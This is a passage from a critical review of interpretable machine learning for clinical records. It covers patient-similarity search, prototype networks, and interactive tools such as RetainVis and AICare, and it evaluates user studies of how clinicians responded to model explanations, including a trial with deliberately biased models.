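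Sushil and colleagues trained two non-recurrent models on the notes of about 25,000 MIMIC-III patients. They tested the resulting patient vectors by using them to predict death, sex and the main types of diagnosis and procedure. The vectors did better than word counts when there were few positive cases and no words in the notes directly indicated the answer. These results show that the vectors held useful information, but not that patients with similar vectors were clinically alike.

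They also developed two ways to look inside. One of their models was an autoencoder, so they could measure how accurately it rebuilt each word. A word that it rebuilds badly probably has little presence in the vector. They then measured how sensitive a prediction was to each original word, by following the effect of the word on the vector $R$ and the effect of the vector on the prediction $o$:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial o}{\partial R_k}\,\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial z_i}$$

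Here $z_i$ is the input for word $i$. The first method describes the whole set of patients and the second explains a classification, so neither shows a doctor why the search returned a particular patient.

A more direct test would be to delete something from the new patient's record, such as the diabetes codes, and run the search again. If a matched patient drops from second place to 400th, the match depended on those codes. Deletion can produce unrealistic records, as it does when researchers test attributions. If clinicians had checked the labels on a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries, the system could instead list the entries that are active in both patients.

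### Distances trained for a stated purpose

If similarity depends on the question, one remedy is to train a separate measure for each question, so that the doctor knows what the distance is supposed to mean. The kidney disease study did this by training LSTMs to separate the stages of disease, but its results show that training for a specific purpose doesn't guarantee a well-organised set of vectors.

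Kumar and colleagues measured how well the stages were separated using the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within groups to the distance between their centres. Lower values mean better separation. The time-aware LSTM had the best average, 9.91, compared with 15.85 for the plain LSTM and 20.72 for the LSTM with attention. But 9.91 is still poor. The combined spread of a typical stage and the stage it is most confused with is about ten times the distance between their centres, so the groups overlap heavily.

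The index also varied widely when the researchers repeated the training on different parts of the data, from 4.17 to 51.37 for the plain LSTM. They calculated it on two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE, a method that distorts distances to make data easier to view, so some of the variation may come from the maps. The accuracy of 74% is better evidence that the time-aware network learned the stages. However, the stages came from diagnosis codes, and two of the eight categories, "other" and "unspecified", are not stages.

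Zelina and colleagues tried the simpler method of keeping only the parts of each note that concerned the question. For one combination of methods, this raised agreement with clinicians on family history from 0.21 to 0.39 but lowered agreement on type of tumour from 0.53 to 0.37. The discarded text probably contained useful clues about the tumour, such as the treatment. Because a sensible restriction can make the matches worse, a purpose-built measure needs its own test.

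### Explicit criteria combined with vectors

Another remedy is to filter patients by explicit criteria first, as the search for tumour boards does, and then rank those who remain by their vectors. Requiring pneumonia would exclude the liver failure patient in the first example. Filtering by age would also help, since the breast cancer notes left it out.

Strict criteria can leave almost no matching patients in a database. If one patient in ten meets each of five unrelated criteria, a hospital with 100,000 patients will have about one who meets them all. A missing or wrong code can also exclude a patient who should have matched.

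The assistant built by Chen and colleagues combines two scores instead of filtering, which is less strict but can let a poor match through. It compares a new case with 36,000 others, scoring each for shared keywords, such as diagnoses and treatments, and for vector similarity. If the two scores count equally, a case with a keyword score of 0.2 and a vector score of 0.95 averages 0.575. It ranks above a case with scores of 0.7 and 0.4, which averages 0.55, even though it may not have the right diagnosis.

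Chen and colleagues tested whether the retrieved cases helped language models answer medical exam questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, adding similar cases raised the score on one exam from 84.6% to 85.1% and on another from 86.8% to 91.4%. Adding clinical guidelines instead raised the scores to 87.0% and 95.2%, and adding both raised them to 91.2% and 97.1%. The cases seem to have helped, but an exam question has a known answer and doesn't require the system to find the right past patient. The models also wrote treatment plans for 1,000 MIMIC-IV notes, which were scored by how closely they resembled the original plans. Half of the case database also came from MIMIC-IV, so any overlap between the database and those notes would make the results look better.

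The other half of the database consists of synthetic patients from a simulator. These may be acceptable for testing software, but a doctor who wants to know how similar people fared would be learning about the simulator's rules. The system also highlights medical terms in the retrieved case in yellow or red, depending on how similar each term is to the doctor's query. The colours don't show how much each term raised the case's rank, so they don't faithfully explain the match.

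### Networks that explain by prototype cases

In the searches described so far, the network makes its prediction without using the neighbours. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, introduced a network, ProSeNet, that has to make its prediction by comparing each new case with a small set of typical cases, called prototypes. A recurrent network reads the sequence, and its last hidden state $e$ is compared with each prototype's vector $p_i$:

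$$a_i = \exp\big(-\lVert e - p_i\rVert^2\big)$$

The similarity $a_i$ is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The network multiplies the similarities by weights that can't be negative, adds the results to get a score for each class, and turns the scores into probabilities.

In an invented example, a model has one prototype for an abnormal heartbeat, with a weight of 5, and one for a normal heartbeat, with a weight of 4. If a new heartbeat has a squared distance of 0.2 from the first and 1.6 from the second, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.20. Multiplying these by the weights gives scores of 4.1 for abnormal and 0.8 for normal, which translate to a 96% probability that the heartbeat is abnormal.

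During training, the method regularly replaces each prototype's vector with that of the nearest real training example, so people can look at the case the prototype stands for. An expert can also add, change or delete prototypes, and the network then adjusts to the new set.

This design removes the problem of arbitrary scale, because tripling one of the numbers in the hidden state and in every prototype would change the similarities and therefore the predictions. The match is also faithful in a limited sense, because the network uses it to make the prediction.

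Ming and colleagues tested ProSeNet on about 21,000 heartbeats from electrocardiograms, which it sorted into five types. With 23 prototypes, it classified 97.7% of them correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary bidirectional LSTM. Its average precision was lower (85.0% compared with 90.0%), but its average recall was higher (92.6% compared with 89.3%). Two cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful. However, a single heartbeat can be taken in at a glance, unlike a patient's record with 200 visits.

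Among the datasets used to test ProSeNet, the most similar to diagnosis codes was a set of fault codes from 12,000 vehicles. ProSeNet predicted future faults about as well as an ordinary LSTM, but the average vehicle had only 2.31 events in its history. For longer sequences, the researchers developed a way to remove unimportant events from the prototypes, which cut the average length of protein prototypes from 274.5 to 130.7 units without a significant loss of accuracy. They did not try this method on patient records.

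One study used restaurant reviews to test whether people agreed with a network's matches. Participants read a review and picked which of three prototypes expressed the most similar feeling. The network's choice agreed with the most popular answer on 61.8% of questions, compared with 66.7% for the average participant. The network was therefore nearly as good as a typical person, but the test doesn't show whether clinicians would agree with its matches between patients, which, unlike restaurant reviews, take medical training to judge.

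A model that uses prototypes can also match patients who have the same risk but different illnesses. A ProSeNet trained to predict death could match a patient with pneumonia to a prototype with liver failure. The match would faithfully explain the prediction, but it wouldn't help a doctor choose an antibiotic. The doctor could see the liver failure and disregard the case, but couldn't see why the model placed the two patients together, because the recurrent network that produces the vectors is as hard to interpret as any other.

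### Effects on clinical decisions

No study appears to have shown that searching learned patient vectors improves a clinical decision. Zelina and colleagues suggest using their method for treatment recommendations and warnings about side effects, but the clinicians in their study only rated how similar patients were. Chen and colleagues tested language models rather than doctors. To find out whether a search helps, researchers would need to give it to some doctors and not others, then compare the two groups' decisions or their patients' outcomes.

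Even a search that found clinically similar patients would often return too few to answer a doctor's question. If three of the five nearest patients survived, the survival rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. With 60 survivors among the 100 nearest patients, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%, but most of those patients would be less similar to the doctor's patient than the nearest five.

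## What happened when clinicians used the explanations

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first tools that let people edit a patient's history and watch a recurrent network's prediction change. Medical experts on the team helped decide what the tool should do. They wanted an overview of all the patients, a way to pick out groups, and a view of how each visit and code affected one person's risk. They also wanted to test hypothetical changes to a record and to correct the model when it conflicted with medical knowledge.

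### Editing a record in RetainVis

The tool runs on a modified version of RETAIN that reads visits in both directions and accounts for the time between them. Kwon and colleagues trained this version on Korean insurance records from the first half of a year to predict who would be diagnosed with heart failure in the second half. They used 5,730 patients with heart failure and ten matched controls for each. The modified network had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.905 for the original RETAIN.

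A user can add or remove codes, or drag a visit to another date. The tool then reruns the network and draws the new risk curve over the old one. Unlike RETAIN's contribution scores, the new curve accounts for how these edits change the attention weights.

Users can also tell the tool that certain codes should count for more or less. It then retrains part of the network to minimise

$$L = e^{-s_{pos} + s_{neg}}$$

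where $s_{pos}$ is the total contribution of the codes the user wants to strengthen and $s_{neg}$ is the total for those they want to weaken. If two codes that should count for more contribute 0.5 between them, the loss is 0.61. Raising their total to 1.8 reduces it to 0.17. To keep the attention weights from changing as well, Kwon and colleagues gave the network two sets of code embeddings, one for computing the weights and one for computing the score, and they retrain only the second. The update takes less than a second.

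This comes closer to the editing that Caruana's team could do than anything the original RETAIN allowed. But the formula doesn't include patients' outcomes, so the network moves towards the user's opinion whether or not that opinion is right. All patients share the embeddings, so a change made for one person with hypertension affects everyone else with that code. After correcting the model for two patients, the researchers found that the average predicted risk in a test dataset had risen from 0.812 to 0.814. They describe this as better performance, but a higher average is an improvement only if the predicted risk rises for patients who go on to have the predicted outcome.

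### What the case study could show

The case study follows Jane, a fictitious analyst who explores real records of patients with heart failure. She selects a group with very high predicted risk and finds that high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke contribute most to the predictions, which fits what doctors already knew. She also finds 230 patients for whom a diagnosis code from traditional Korean medicine contributes strongly. Jane thinks this might be worth studying, though the code could simply indicate which patients visit traditional clinics.

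Jane then looks at a patient whose heart failure the model missed, giving a predicted risk of only 0.076. The patient had several injuries in May, which Jane suspects distorted the prediction. She removes the injuries and the related drugs, moves some visits closer together and asks the tool to strengthen four codes, including hypertension. The predicted risk rises to 0.600.

Jane made several changes at once, including a retraining step designed to raise the score, so it is hard to tell why the model missed the patient. She also knew that the patient had developed heart failure. A doctor with a new patient wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the prediction, and could use the same steps to make a wrong one look right. Removing only the injuries and rerunning the network would have tested her idea better.

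Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested whether the tool helps people solve problems. Two experts who commented on it thought it showed too much. They warned that a doctor would have to check every contribution score, which could slow decisions. They preferred a tool that highlights a few points worth discussing and shows the justification only on request. The researchers concluded that the full version would suit people exploring data, and that clinicians needed something simpler.

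Li, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Marrying Medical Domain Knowledge With Deep Learning on Electronic Health Records*, tried a similar tool with a physician who had helped to design it. The physician added drugs to patients' records to see how the predicted risk of heart failure changed. Adding a drug that doctors typically prescribe for heart failure lowered one patient's predicted risk only slightly, and adding drugs for high blood pressure lowered it more. For some patients, adding a loop diuretic, which removes excess fluid, raised the predicted risk.

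The physician sensibly read the last result as a warning sign, since a patient who needs a loop diuretic may already have early heart failure. Li and colleagues had expected this kind of problem and tried to reduce it by training on matched groups of patients who did and did not take drugs, but the result suggests that matching didn't remove it completely. The physician also praised the tool for showing the consequences of prescribing a drug, but it can't show them, and neither could the drug experiment with RETAIN.

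### AICare in dialysis and obstetric care

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, measured how clinicians performed with and without such a tool. Their system, AICare, was already in use at the Chinese hospitals that took part. In kidney departments, it predicts whether a patient on dialysis will die within a year, and in obstetrics, whether a woman expecting twins will give birth prematurely. Bidirectional GRUs process the measurements, and attention layers combine the results and assign each measurement an importance score.

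The screen has four parts:

- A curve shows the patient's predicted risk at each visit, with important measurements such as albumin plotted over it. Larger markers indicate higher importance.
- A ranked list gives every measurement's latest value and its importance as a percentage. Clicking on one adds its history to the risk curve.
- A written summary from DeepSeek, a language model, describes the main factors and suggests what to do.
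- A population view plots a measurement's value against its importance and the predicted risk, using 100 randomly chosen samples.

RetainVis calculates each point on its risk curve from only the visits up to that date. Otherwise, in any network that reads visits in both directions, the early part of the curve could reflect later events and make the model look better at predicting them than it was. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether AICare does the same.

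Sixteen clinicians took part, 13 from kidney departments and three from obstetrics. They included senior doctors, nurses and medical students. Each assessed ten past patients, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same data. Nine used AICare first, and the other seven used the summary first. For each patient, they chose one of four risk levels and rated their confidence.

| Measure | Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare | p-value |
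|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | .023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 |
| Seconds per patient | 12 | 113 | 118 | .774 |
| Correct assessments | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | .619 |

The clinicians found the work easier and felt surer of their answers, but they were no faster, and the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Only eight clinicians contributed to the accuracy figures, and each assessed five patients per condition, so the 10-point gain amounts to 29 correct assessments out of 40 instead of 25.

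The results for workload and confidence are less certain than the p-values suggest. Neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing four outcomes, which would require a p-value below .0125. Both are also self-ratings by people who knew when they were using the tool, at hospitals where some of its developers worked.

Even if the effects are real, they can't be credited to the explanations alone. AICare gave clinicians a prediction, an explanation and interactive charts together, and without it they had none of these. A plain chart of each patient's test results might have reduced their workload just as much. One resident doctor found the trend charts easy to understand because a drop in haemoglobin quickly made them think of bleeding, and a chart can show such a drop without a model.

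### How good the model was on the study patients

The kidney model had an AUROC of 0.898 in cross-validation but 0.643 on the ten patients used to measure accuracy. A lower score was likely, because Zhu and colleagues had deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong, to see how clinicians would react. The 0.643 is also very rough, because it is based on so few patients. The reported results imply that three of the ten died, which leaves only 21 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, and the model ranked the equivalent of 13.5 of these pairs correctly. Another table in the paper lists five deaths among the same ten patients, so either that table or the reported results must be wrong.

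At its chosen threshold, the model classified eight of the ten patients correctly. The clinicians scored 72.5% with its help, no better than the model alone. To do better, they had to recognise which of its predictions to reject, and the study doesn't report how often they did.

### More confidence without a shown gain in accuracy

A doctor's confidence affects whether they ask for advice. Suppose a doctor assesses 100 patients, is wrong about 30, and asks a colleague whenever they feel unsure. If they feel unsure about 20 of those 30, the colleague has a chance to correct those mistakes, and the other ten go unchecked. If a tool makes the doctor more confident, so that they feel unsure about only ten, 20 go unchecked. The doctor's own assessments are no worse than before, but more errors reach patients.

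A rise in confidence would be useful if it came mainly when the clinicians were right. Zhu and colleagues report only average confidence, so we can't tell whether it rose just as much when they were wrong. They attribute the increase to clinicians checking the model's evidence, which may be true, but people can also feel surer simply because a computer agrees with them.

### Senior and junior staff

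The accuracy of the five senior clinicians rose from 56% to 80% with AICare, while that of the three juniors fell from 73.3% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the juniors' fall was a difference of only two answers, from 11 correct out of 15 to nine. These results therefore do not establish that such tools help experts and mislead beginners.

The labels are doubtful too. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with up to five years of experience, but only one of the eight clinicians at this hospital fits that definition. The group sizes match if they counted the two nurses as junior, although both had 11 to 15 years of experience. The comparison would then be largely between doctors and nurses.

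The evidence on how juniors used the tool comes from the same three people. Screen recordings showed that senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for juniors. Seniors also moved between the curve and the current results more often (1.69 times compared with 0.40) and looked further down the ranked list. They took about 18 seconds longer per patient with AICare than without it, while juniors took about 36 seconds less.

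Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts challenging the model while juniors used it to help build their own analysis. Their interviews give some support to the claim about experts, since one chief physician described using the tool to check whether her reasoning agreed with the data. But mouse movements don't show what someone is thinking. A senior doctor may have hovered over a chart because it was hard to read, and several participants called the risk curve messy or overwhelming when it showed many measurements.

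The juniors would also have behaved this way if they had accepted the prediction and moved on. The researchers warn that beginners might treat the output as a conclusion instead of a hypothesis. They suggest showing only the overall trend and the three main factors at first, with the rest available on request. The experts asked the RetainVis team for something similar eight years earlier.

### The importance scores were not tested for faithfulness

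Zhu and colleagues report no test of whether the model's predictions depend on the measurements that AICare ranks highest. The rankings come from attention layers, so the doubts about attention weights apply to them too. A deletion test could have checked the rankings without involving clinicians.

The clinicians' own checks can't fill this gap. A doctor who clicks on albumin can confirm that it has been falling, but not that the network used this fact. Participants said they trusted the tool when its ranking fitted medical knowledge, so they were judging whether the ranking was plausible.

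Two doctors' reactions show why it matters whether the scores are faithful to how the model makes its predictions. One usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, and said that seeing sodium and parathyroid hormone ranked highly "opened up my thinking". Another distrusted the tool because it prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a context where she thought this made no sense. The first doctor may have found a useful lead and the second a flaw in the model if the scores are faithful, but otherwise both were reacting to numbers that had little to do with the prediction.

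The written summary can introduce further errors. In one case it flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. The importance scores run from 0 to 1 and don't indicate whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk, so the language model may have misread a high score for the absence of digestive disease as a sign of the disease. Its instructions also required detail but prohibited quoting the patient's values, which makes its statements harder to check.

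Zhu and colleagues plan to let clinicians edit a laboratory value and see how the risk curve changes, much as RetainVis users could edit codes. Doctors could then check whether a highly ranked measurement affects the prediction.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare a prediction shown with an explanation to the same prediction shown alone. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a deep learning model that recommends insulin doses from hospital records. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases under three conditions, at least a week apart: first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those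 of three specialists.

| | No AI | Dose only | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (insulin units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explained dose than with no AI, and the improvement was significant among juniors but not seniors. But the improvement from adding the explanation, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not statistically significant. The clinicians also saw the conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the cases a third time. Their confidence rose at each step, but again the study can't show that the extra confidence from the explanation was justified.

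The way He and colleagues produced the explanations raises another concern. They used a relative of Shapley values that also scores pairs of inputs, and estimated the scores by regression, as KernelSHAP does. They then added penalties for explanations that broke medical rules. In simplified form, the method minimises

$$\sum_m w_m\,(\alpha \cdot x_m - y_m)^2 + \sum_k \lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of scores, $x_m$ is an altered version of the patient's record, $y_m$ is the model's output for it, and $w_m$ is its weight in the regression. The first sum makes the scores match the model's behaviour, and the second makes them match what doctors expect. Each $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly one rule counts.

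For one patient, the original explanation gave a negative score to a combination of less insulin and rising blood glucose, as if the combination called for a lower dose. Doctors considered this wrong, and the penalty turned the score positive. But the insulin model hadn't changed, so if it did respond to that combination by lowering the dose, the corrected explanation hid a fault that the original had exposed. Across 40 cases, the share of explanation items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but this shows only that the explanations became more plausible.

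He and colleagues also tested whether clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations. For ten cases, they kept the model's recommended dose but shuffled the explanation so that it made no medical sense, without telling the clinicians. On a score that combined accuracy and confidence, the tool then helped less or did harm, especially for juniors, so the clinicians did respond to the content. Some of the drop may have been reasonable, however, because a nonsensical explanation is grounds for doubt even when the dose is right.

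*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of brain scans in which explanations had a similarly small effect. The 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

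### When the model is biased

A useful explanation should also help people reject bad advice, and a study that includes only good advice can't test this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians more willing to agree with the advice will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

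Jabbour and colleagues tested both good and bad AI advice in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were.

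Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays. For the age-biased model, they highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and Healthcare Dive report how this changed:

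| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard one. The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the standard model, they added 1.5 points to the prediction's benefit.

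Unfaithful explanations are unlikely to be the main reason for the failure in this study. The researchers had built the bias into the model, and the heat maps showed roughly where it came from. A clinician still had to notice that the bones were highlighted, realise that bone density reflects age and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, and many therefore had no reason to look for such a pattern.

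The results may not apply directly to explanations of predictions made from patient records. A ranked list can show that a prediction depends mainly on age, which is much easier to understand than a patch of colour on a collarbone. The researchers suggest that text might work better than images. But older people do get pneumonia more often, so a doctor who saw "age" at the top of the list might still accept the model's reliance on age as sensible.

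Researchers could run a similar trial with patient records, using a recurrent network they had trained to rely on a known shortcut, such as the hour of a blood test. Some clinicians would see only the prediction, while others would also see a ranked list or be able to edit the record. Researchers could count how often each group followed wrong predictions and check whether the clinicians were less confident when they did.
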